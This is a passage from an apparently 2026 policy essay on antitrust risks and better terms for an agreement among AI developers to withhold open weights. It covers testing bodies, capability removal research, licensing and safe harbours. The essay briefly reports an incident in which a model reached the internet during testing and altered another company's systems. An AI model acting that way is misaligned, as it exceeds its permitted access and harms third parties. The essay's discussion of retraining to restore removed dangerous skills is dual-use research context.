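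Signatories to the example agreement couldn't safely rely on informal encouragement from officials, such as support voiced at a White House meeting. When oil companies bought up surplus petrol in the 1930s to keep prices from falling, they said that federal officials had known about the programme and approved of it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorised the programme.

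A statute would solve the legal problem most cleanly. If Congress banned developers from publishing weights above a threshold, firms that complied would be following the law rather than conspiring. But Felstead thinks Congress is unlikely to require even a pause soon. By November, Amodei too had moved from waivers to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law with speed limits on AI that improves itself, along with steps Anthropic would take without waiting for its competitors. Legislation and unilateral steps both avoid most of the antitrust risk because neither requires an agreement among competitors.

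### Lawful restraints that entrench, and unlawful ones that don't

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies to agreements, but firms can become entrenched with or without one. Illegality and entrenchment often occur together, but showing one does not prove the other.

If the five firms each withheld their strongest weights independently, start-ups would lose just as much, but nobody could sue under section 1. A law with a fixed threshold could entrench the closed firms more deeply than a contract, because it would bind outsiders and might never expire. The firms could lawfully campaign together for that law, even if their only aim was to get rid of cheaper competitors. An antitrust exemption would make the example agreement legal, but the agreement would still harm a start-up as much as before.

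An agreement can also be illegal without entrenching anyone. In *Socony-Vacuum*, the Supreme Court said that competitors who conspire to fix prices break the law even if they have no power to succeed. If a court treated the example agreement like price fixing, the five signatories could lose their case even though Moonshot had published a better model months earlier and customers had noticed no difference.

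The law is also a poor guide to whether an agreement is worth having. A court that follows *Professional Engineers* would not consider the lives an agreement might save. It could strike down a promise that prevented an epidemic but slightly harmed competition, and the signatories would then have to ask Congress to permit it.

A plaintiff could win and still not get any weights. A court can cancel the promise and award damages, but it would be unlikely to order a firm to publish a model that the firm thinks is dangerous. The four closed firms would go on selling access. The fifth would be free to publish again, but it might no longer want to after two years of selling access to its best models.

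## Terms that would reduce the harm to competition

Much of the example agreement's harm to competition comes from terms that the five firms could change without publishing anything dangerous. A court can strike down the agreement but can't easily redraft it.

### Who sets the score

The most obvious change is to have an outside body, rather than the companies in the agreement, set the score at which weights are withheld. Start-ups that build on open models would then not face a limit chosen by their competitors. But many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that sell them, so an outside body may set the score too high or too low.

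That body could be public or private. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a federal framework under which CAISI would have to test frontier models before release. Because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch. But CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline, so the strength of the requirement would depend on whether the agency had enough staff to finish its tests on time.

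Any agreement needs a rule for what happens when test results are late. If the testing body is understaffed, letting firms publish the weights at the deadline lets dangerous models through, while making them wait for the result creates a barrier to entry. A drafter could reasonably allow publication at the deadline when the risk is hacking, where defenders can repair some of the damage, and require firms to wait when the risk is biological.

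Letting each firm judge its own models would be cheaper but unreliable. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that OpenAI published gpt-oss after concluding that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models. By that standard, each release makes the next one easier to justify. Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations.

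The signatories can influence an outside body too. If the cutoff score it sets is repeatedly just below the score of the next model from a firm that publishes weights, the closed firms are probably still influencing its decisions.

### Testing for named dangers

The example agreement names two dangers, but a hacking test can easily measure general programming skill instead. A better test would measure whether a model can complete an attack, such as running its own code on a defended computer. Start-ups could then still get the weights of coding models that can't do this.

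If an agreement uses a biology test to decide which models to withhold, the test should measure whether a model gets people through the steps where they usually fail. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that the hard parts of making a biological weapon are hands-on skill, laboratory access, materials and equipment, and that text matters less. If so, a test of textbook knowledge would keep useful models from drug companies and protect hardly anyone.

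A short list of dangers will miss some. A testing contractor's setup error let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet during cybersecurity testing, and the model then altered another company's internal systems. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* cites the incident in arguing that Meta should test the open version of its next model just as rigorously. A test of deliberate hacking might not catch this kind of behaviour. The testing body therefore needs the power to add dangers to the list, although it could also use that power to withhold almost any model's weights.

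Comparing how models rank on danger tests and on general capability would help reveal a threshold that had become too broad. If the models that fail the danger tests are always the ones with the highest general scores, the threshold is in effect limiting general capability. The two rankings can differ, as they did for Kimi K3, which was near the frontier in general ability but well behind in hacking.

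### Removing dangerous skills before release

A narrow threshold would help entrants most if developers could build models that were strong in general but weak at the named dangers. A developer could then pass the frontier in general ability and still publish the weights. Users can undo safety training, so researchers have tried to control what the model learns in the first place.

The simplest method is to filter the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a keyword list to flag documents that might contain knowledge relevant to biological weapons. In one version, a small AI model then checked some of the flagged documents, which took less than 1 percent of the training compute. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the filtered data, then tried to teach them the missing material using up to 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood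 over ten times as much retraining as models protected by earlier methods, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

As O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, 300 million tokens is not very much. But an attacker may struggle to find the right text, since the harmless substitute the researchers used came from a project that cost more than $200,000. A more serious weakness is that the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. None of the defences the researchers tried withstood retraining combined with supplied information.

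Filtering training data can also remove useful knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares a filter that removed only biology articles with a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. A developer has to choose between leaving in some dangerous text and losing some useful text.

Modular training is meant to make that choice less stark. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added small modules to a model, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module always learns from them, but the main network only sometimes does. The specialised knowledge therefore collects mostly in the module, which the developer can delete before release. In models with up to 5 billion weights, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data.

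The method also works better than filtering when the training data is badly labelled. When half the training text had no labels, the modular model did about as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through training. A model trained on filtered data did as well as an ordinary model 85 percent of the way through.

Modular training could help competition because it is cheap. One training run produced five versions of the model, which would otherwise have taken five separate runs. A developer could rent the full model to approved laboratories and publish the same model without the virology module.

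In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further and repeatedly trained a model to get worse at an unwanted subject while it was learning everything else. For a model with 1 billion weights, restoring the knowledge took more than 20 times as much text as after filtering alone. But the unwanted subject was medicine, which many companies would want a model to know.

All these models are small, and nobody has shown that the methods work on frontier models. Roland and colleagues warn that clean separation may be impossible where dangerous and useful skills overlap. This overlap is probably a bigger obstacle for hacking than for biology. The researchers trained their cybersecurity module on academic papers, so deleting it doesn't show that a developer can make a model bad at hacking while keeping it good at programming.

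Specialised biology models raise further doubts. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from the genomes they trained it on. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that retraining Evo 2 on those viruses can improve some of its potentially dangerous abilities. Thinking Machines, which supports open weights, still treats separating dangerous capabilities from general intelligence as a research question in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*.

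The testing body should try to restore the removed skills before release and keep trying afterwards. If it can restore them cheaply, the removal has failed as a safety measure. The removal also fails to help entrants if it damages the model's other skills so much that hardly anyone uses the published version.

### End dates and delayed release

The example agreement ends after two years, but the signatories can renew it without justification. A one-year term, renewable only on published evidence, would give entrants an earlier and more reliable end date. The evidence could include how many models failed the tests, whether outsiders had published comparable models, and how many flaws defenders had repaired during the term.

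An American law on joint research protects registered ventures from treble damages but excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, proposes amending the law to allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, through a "transparent, time-limited, and reviewable process".

An agreement must also assign the burden of proof. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that developers should open models only when there is credible evidence that they can effectively mitigate the risks. Under an evidence-based renewal, by contrast, firms that want to keep withholding must justify it. This is better for entrants, but proof of a danger may arrive only after an attack. The burden could therefore depend on the type of risk, with firms having to justify continued withholding when the concern is hacking and publication when it is biology.

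Each model withheld for its hacking ability could also have its own release date, say six months after it failed the test. Developers would then release models at different times instead of all at once when the agreement ended, and start-ups could plan ahead. Frequent extensions for individual models would suggest that the release dates were not binding. If defenders fixed no more flaws during the delay than they would have otherwise, the delay would hurt entrants without making anyone safer.

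### Access to withheld models

Defenders need early access to withheld models, but giving it to only some of them can harm competition. Madhavi Singh, writing for the competition policy site ProMarket, examined Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave more than 40 companies exclusive access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix security flaws. Participants included Google, which could use the model to secure its browser, and the security company CrowdStrike, but not their smaller rivals. The criteria for choosing members were unclear. An agreement to withhold weights should therefore offer early access to any defender that meets published conditions.

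Start-ups need access as well. In *AI Neutrality*, Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) propose that providers of closed models should not discriminate among customers on price, speed or quality. Such a rule would stop a signatory from giving a competitor slower service, but it may not make access affordable.

In the contract-review example, the closed firm charged 8.5 for its model and the start-up lost 0.5 on each review. The closed firm could comply with a non-discrimination rule by charging its own contract-review division 8.5 too, since that charge would only move money between its own accounts. A stricter rule could bar the firm from selling reviews unless its division would break even at the price outsiders pay for the model. The firm would then have to cut that price to 8, but the start-up would still make no profit.

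Licensing the fifth firm's withheld model to several hosts would help more. The hosts would have to keep the weights secure and monitor customers for misuse. If monitoring added 0.3 to the cost of 2.5 per task, competing hosts would charge about 2.8. The closed firm could then charge at most 5.8, compared with 8.5 if the model were unavailable and 5.5 if anyone could download it.

Wider licensing increases the risk of theft. If each company with a copy of the weights has an independent 1 percent chance of having it stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft is 1 percent when only the developer has a copy and about 10 percent when ten hosts also have one. But if only one or two hosts qualify for a license, they may have no reason to compete on price. However many hosts are licensed, customers still couldn't run the model on their own machines.

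Researchers want to look inside models, which ordinary rented access doesn't allow. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, recommended that the government help independent researchers get access to certain closed models. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) suggests that developers publish small models that resemble their large ones, arguing that safety methods developed on small models often work on large ones. Publishing a small model would be less dangerous than publishing the full one, but also much less useful to a start-up. Researchers would have reason to complain if findings from the small models stopped holding for the large ones.

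### Sharing the cost of tests

The signatories could pay for everyone's tests in proportion to their revenue. Suppose ten full tests a year cost $2 million each and the contributing firms have a combined annual revenue of $50 billion. The $20 million total is 0.04 percent of that revenue. At that rate, a start-up with $4 million in revenue would pay $1,600, whereas a test of its own would cost half its revenue.

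Sharing the fees doesn't shorten the wait for a test result. It also doesn't address the objection, made in the Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap*, that a test would soon be obsolete because users create thousands of variants of a published model. Retraining the model during the test would show some, but not all, of what those variants could do.

Cheap tests also encourage developers to retake the ones they fail. If a dangerous model has a 5 percent chance of passing by mistake, ten independent attempts give it about a 40 percent chance of passing at least once. The body should therefore limit repeat tests and keep some of its questions secret. It should also publish waiting times, because longer waits for small publishers than for signatories would restore the barrier to entry.

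### What firms should give in return for legal protection

These terms would make the agreement less harmful, but competitors would still be agreeing to limit what they supply. Under some proposals, the agreement would get legal protection only if it came with safeguards for competition.

In July 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. The bill would protect firms that share information or coordinate delays in developing or releasing AI, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), whose authors advised on the bill and support it. Any delay would have to address one of six kinds of risk, including help with biological weapons or offensive hacking. Firms would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to reduce that risk. They would also have to notify the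 Justice Department before a coordinated delay, and the department could ask a court to stop them.

The bill protects delays in release, so it might cover a temporary promise to withhold weights. But a firm that signed partly to weaken free competitors would lose its protection if that motive were discovered. None of these safeguards would make up for what customers lose during a delay made in good faith.

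The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 paper by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, proposes a condition that would reduce the harm to competition. AI companies that claimed an antitrust safe harbour, which would legally protect cooperation on safety and on preventing the theft and distillation of their models, would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. Gupta, Fuller and Speer argue that developers often choose Chinese models because irregular American releases are hard to plan around. Regular releases would also let many hosts compete to sell American models.

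If firms had to release the weights of capable models on a schedule in return for legal protection, the public would get models that closed firms otherwise have little reason to release. If "capable" were defined too loosely, a firm could meet its schedule with models that nobody wants. Limiting how far each release may trail the firm's best model would help. A firm could also keep its protection while its models repeatedly failed the evaluation, so protection should end after a certain number of missed releases. The schedule might still pressure evaluators to pass a model they would otherwise have stopped.

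Hanley and Rao reject any exemption and instead propose ways to structure safety talks between companies until the federal government provides leadership. Their approach avoids having to decide which firms deserve protection. But even well-structured talks don't bind anyone to withhold weights. Each firm that learned of a danger would still have to decide alone whether to publish, which is the problem a joint agreement is meant to solve.

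Existing rules may also allow the testing body but not the promise to withhold weights. In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, Abbott (2026) recommends a safe harbour for joint safety testing but would exclude "naked agreements" on output. He suggests using independent administrators to keep commercially sensitive information from passing between competitors. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, supports lenient treatment of safety standards that stay open and non-discriminatory. It would limit its general safe harbour to firms with a combined market share of no more than 20 percent, which five leading AI developers would almost certainly exceed.

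Singh would use an existing procedure in which companies ask the Justice Department to review a plan before they carry it out. For Project Glasswing, the department could examine what information members share, how long their exclusive access lasts and whether the restrictions go further than security requires. A favourable letter from the department doesn't rule out a later case but makes one much less likely. The department issued such letters quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic to companies that supplied medicine and protective equipment.

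Just Security objects that these reviews often take months, which is too slow for urgent cooperation. The delay matters less for a one-year agreement, since the firms can request a review before they sign. Harm could still develop after that review, so the firms should request another at each renewal. The letter also wouldn't stop customers or states from suing.

Jake Gold (2026), who builds AI infrastructure, proposes in *An open letter to Dario* a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public, on the day they release it. Models kept for internal use or research would be exempt. He thinks every other way of slowing frontier AI leads to regulatory capture, because the leading developers help write the rules and can best afford to comply with them. He argues that his rule is too simple for them to "game or dodge".

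Gold's law would remove the protection that closed firms get from secrecy, but it would also require them to publish the most dangerous models immediately. It would also be easier to avoid than he suggests. A developer could offer its best model only to selected businesses, or use it internally to build products that compete with everyone else's. Start-ups could then lose even the rented access they have now. If firms started offering many more models to a few chosen customers and fewer to the public, that would show they were avoiding the law.

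### The revised agreement

The revised example agreement combines the better terms with the publishing duty from the Manhattan Institute's trade. The same five firms sign it, and other developers may join on equal terms.

| Term | Original agreement | Revised agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Score and tests | Signatories set the score and fund the testing body | A government agency sets the score and runs the tests; signatories pay according to revenue |
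| What the tests measure | Hacking skill and biology knowledge | Complete attacks and the hardest steps in weapons work, including after retraining |
| Duration | Two years | One year, renewable on published evidence |
| Models that fail | Weights stay private until the agreement ends | After a failed hacking test, publication six months later; after a failed biology test, only once the skill is gone |
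| Access in the meantime | Each firm decides | Approved hosts may license the fifth firm's model; defenders and researchers get access on published conditions |
| What closed firms publish | Nothing | One capable model a year each, after it passes the tests |
| Outsiders | No effect on the signatories' promises | Signatories may publish once an outsider's open model reaches the same score |

Firms would have much less financial motive to sign. In the earlier example, a strong open release cost the four closed firms 80 a year, so withholding it from month 6 to month 24 saved them 120. A six-month delay saves them 40. They could still profit by paying the fifth firm to sign, because its loss also shrinks, from 45 to 15. But if licensed hosts win nine tenths of the customers that a public release would have won, the closed firms save only 4. If publishing a model a year costs each of them 5,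 together they lose 20 to save 4.

The revised terms reduce the extra cost to customers even more. Suppose customers buy a million tasks a month, and neither rival closed firms nor outsiders hold prices down. The original agreement costs customers an extra 3 per task for 18 months, or 54 million. With competing licensed hosts, the revised agreement costs them an extra 0.3 per task for six months, or 1.8 million. If only one host qualifies and charges 4.5, the closed firm can charge 7.5, and the extra cost rises to 12 million.

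How long the threshold would delay a model's release depends on which test the model fails. If every developer in the world complied, the original agreement would leave open models 24 months behind the frontier after two years. Assuming a normal lag of six months, the revised hacking rule would keep them 12 months behind, however often the signatories renewed it. Models that failed the biology test would have no release date. If most strong models came to fail that test and developers couldn't remove the dangerous skills, companies that need to run a model themselves would be almost as badly off as under the original agreement.

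The clause on outsiders prevents the worst combination of the agreement and government measures. As before, an outsider would publish a comparable model in month 3 without chip controls, or in month 15 with them. The fifth firm would publish in month 6. The model in this case fails only the hacking test.

| | American companies can use such a model from: original | Revised | Attackers can use one from: original | Revised |
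|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement alone | Month 3 | Month 3 | Month 3 | Month 3 |
| Agreement and ban | Month 24 | Month 6 | Month 3 | Month 3 |
| Agreement and chip controls | Month 15 | Month 12 | Month 15 | Month 12 |

With a ban on the outsider's model, American companies get a comparable model 18 months sooner than under the original agreement, and attackers gain nothing they didn't already have. With chip controls, companies and attackers both get a comparable model three months sooner, so the clause helps competition but reduces safety somewhat. The clause also lets the least careful outsider decide when everyone else may publish. The signatories' models could be easier to misuse than the outsider's even with the same score, so the agency would need to check for this before releasing the signatories from their promise.

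The revised agreement could still be illegal. Its narrower terms would help the firms rebut the argument that a milder restriction would be enough, but a judge might refuse to consider the safety benefit.

Persuading firms to sign may also be hard. The terms that protect competitors remove most of the closed firms' commercial reason to agree, so those firms would sign only if they feared misuse or wanted legal protection enough to publish models in return. The administration dismissed their request for a broad exemption in October, so for now there is little protection to offer them. The fifth firm might be easier to persuade, because licence fees could replace some of what it lost during the delay.
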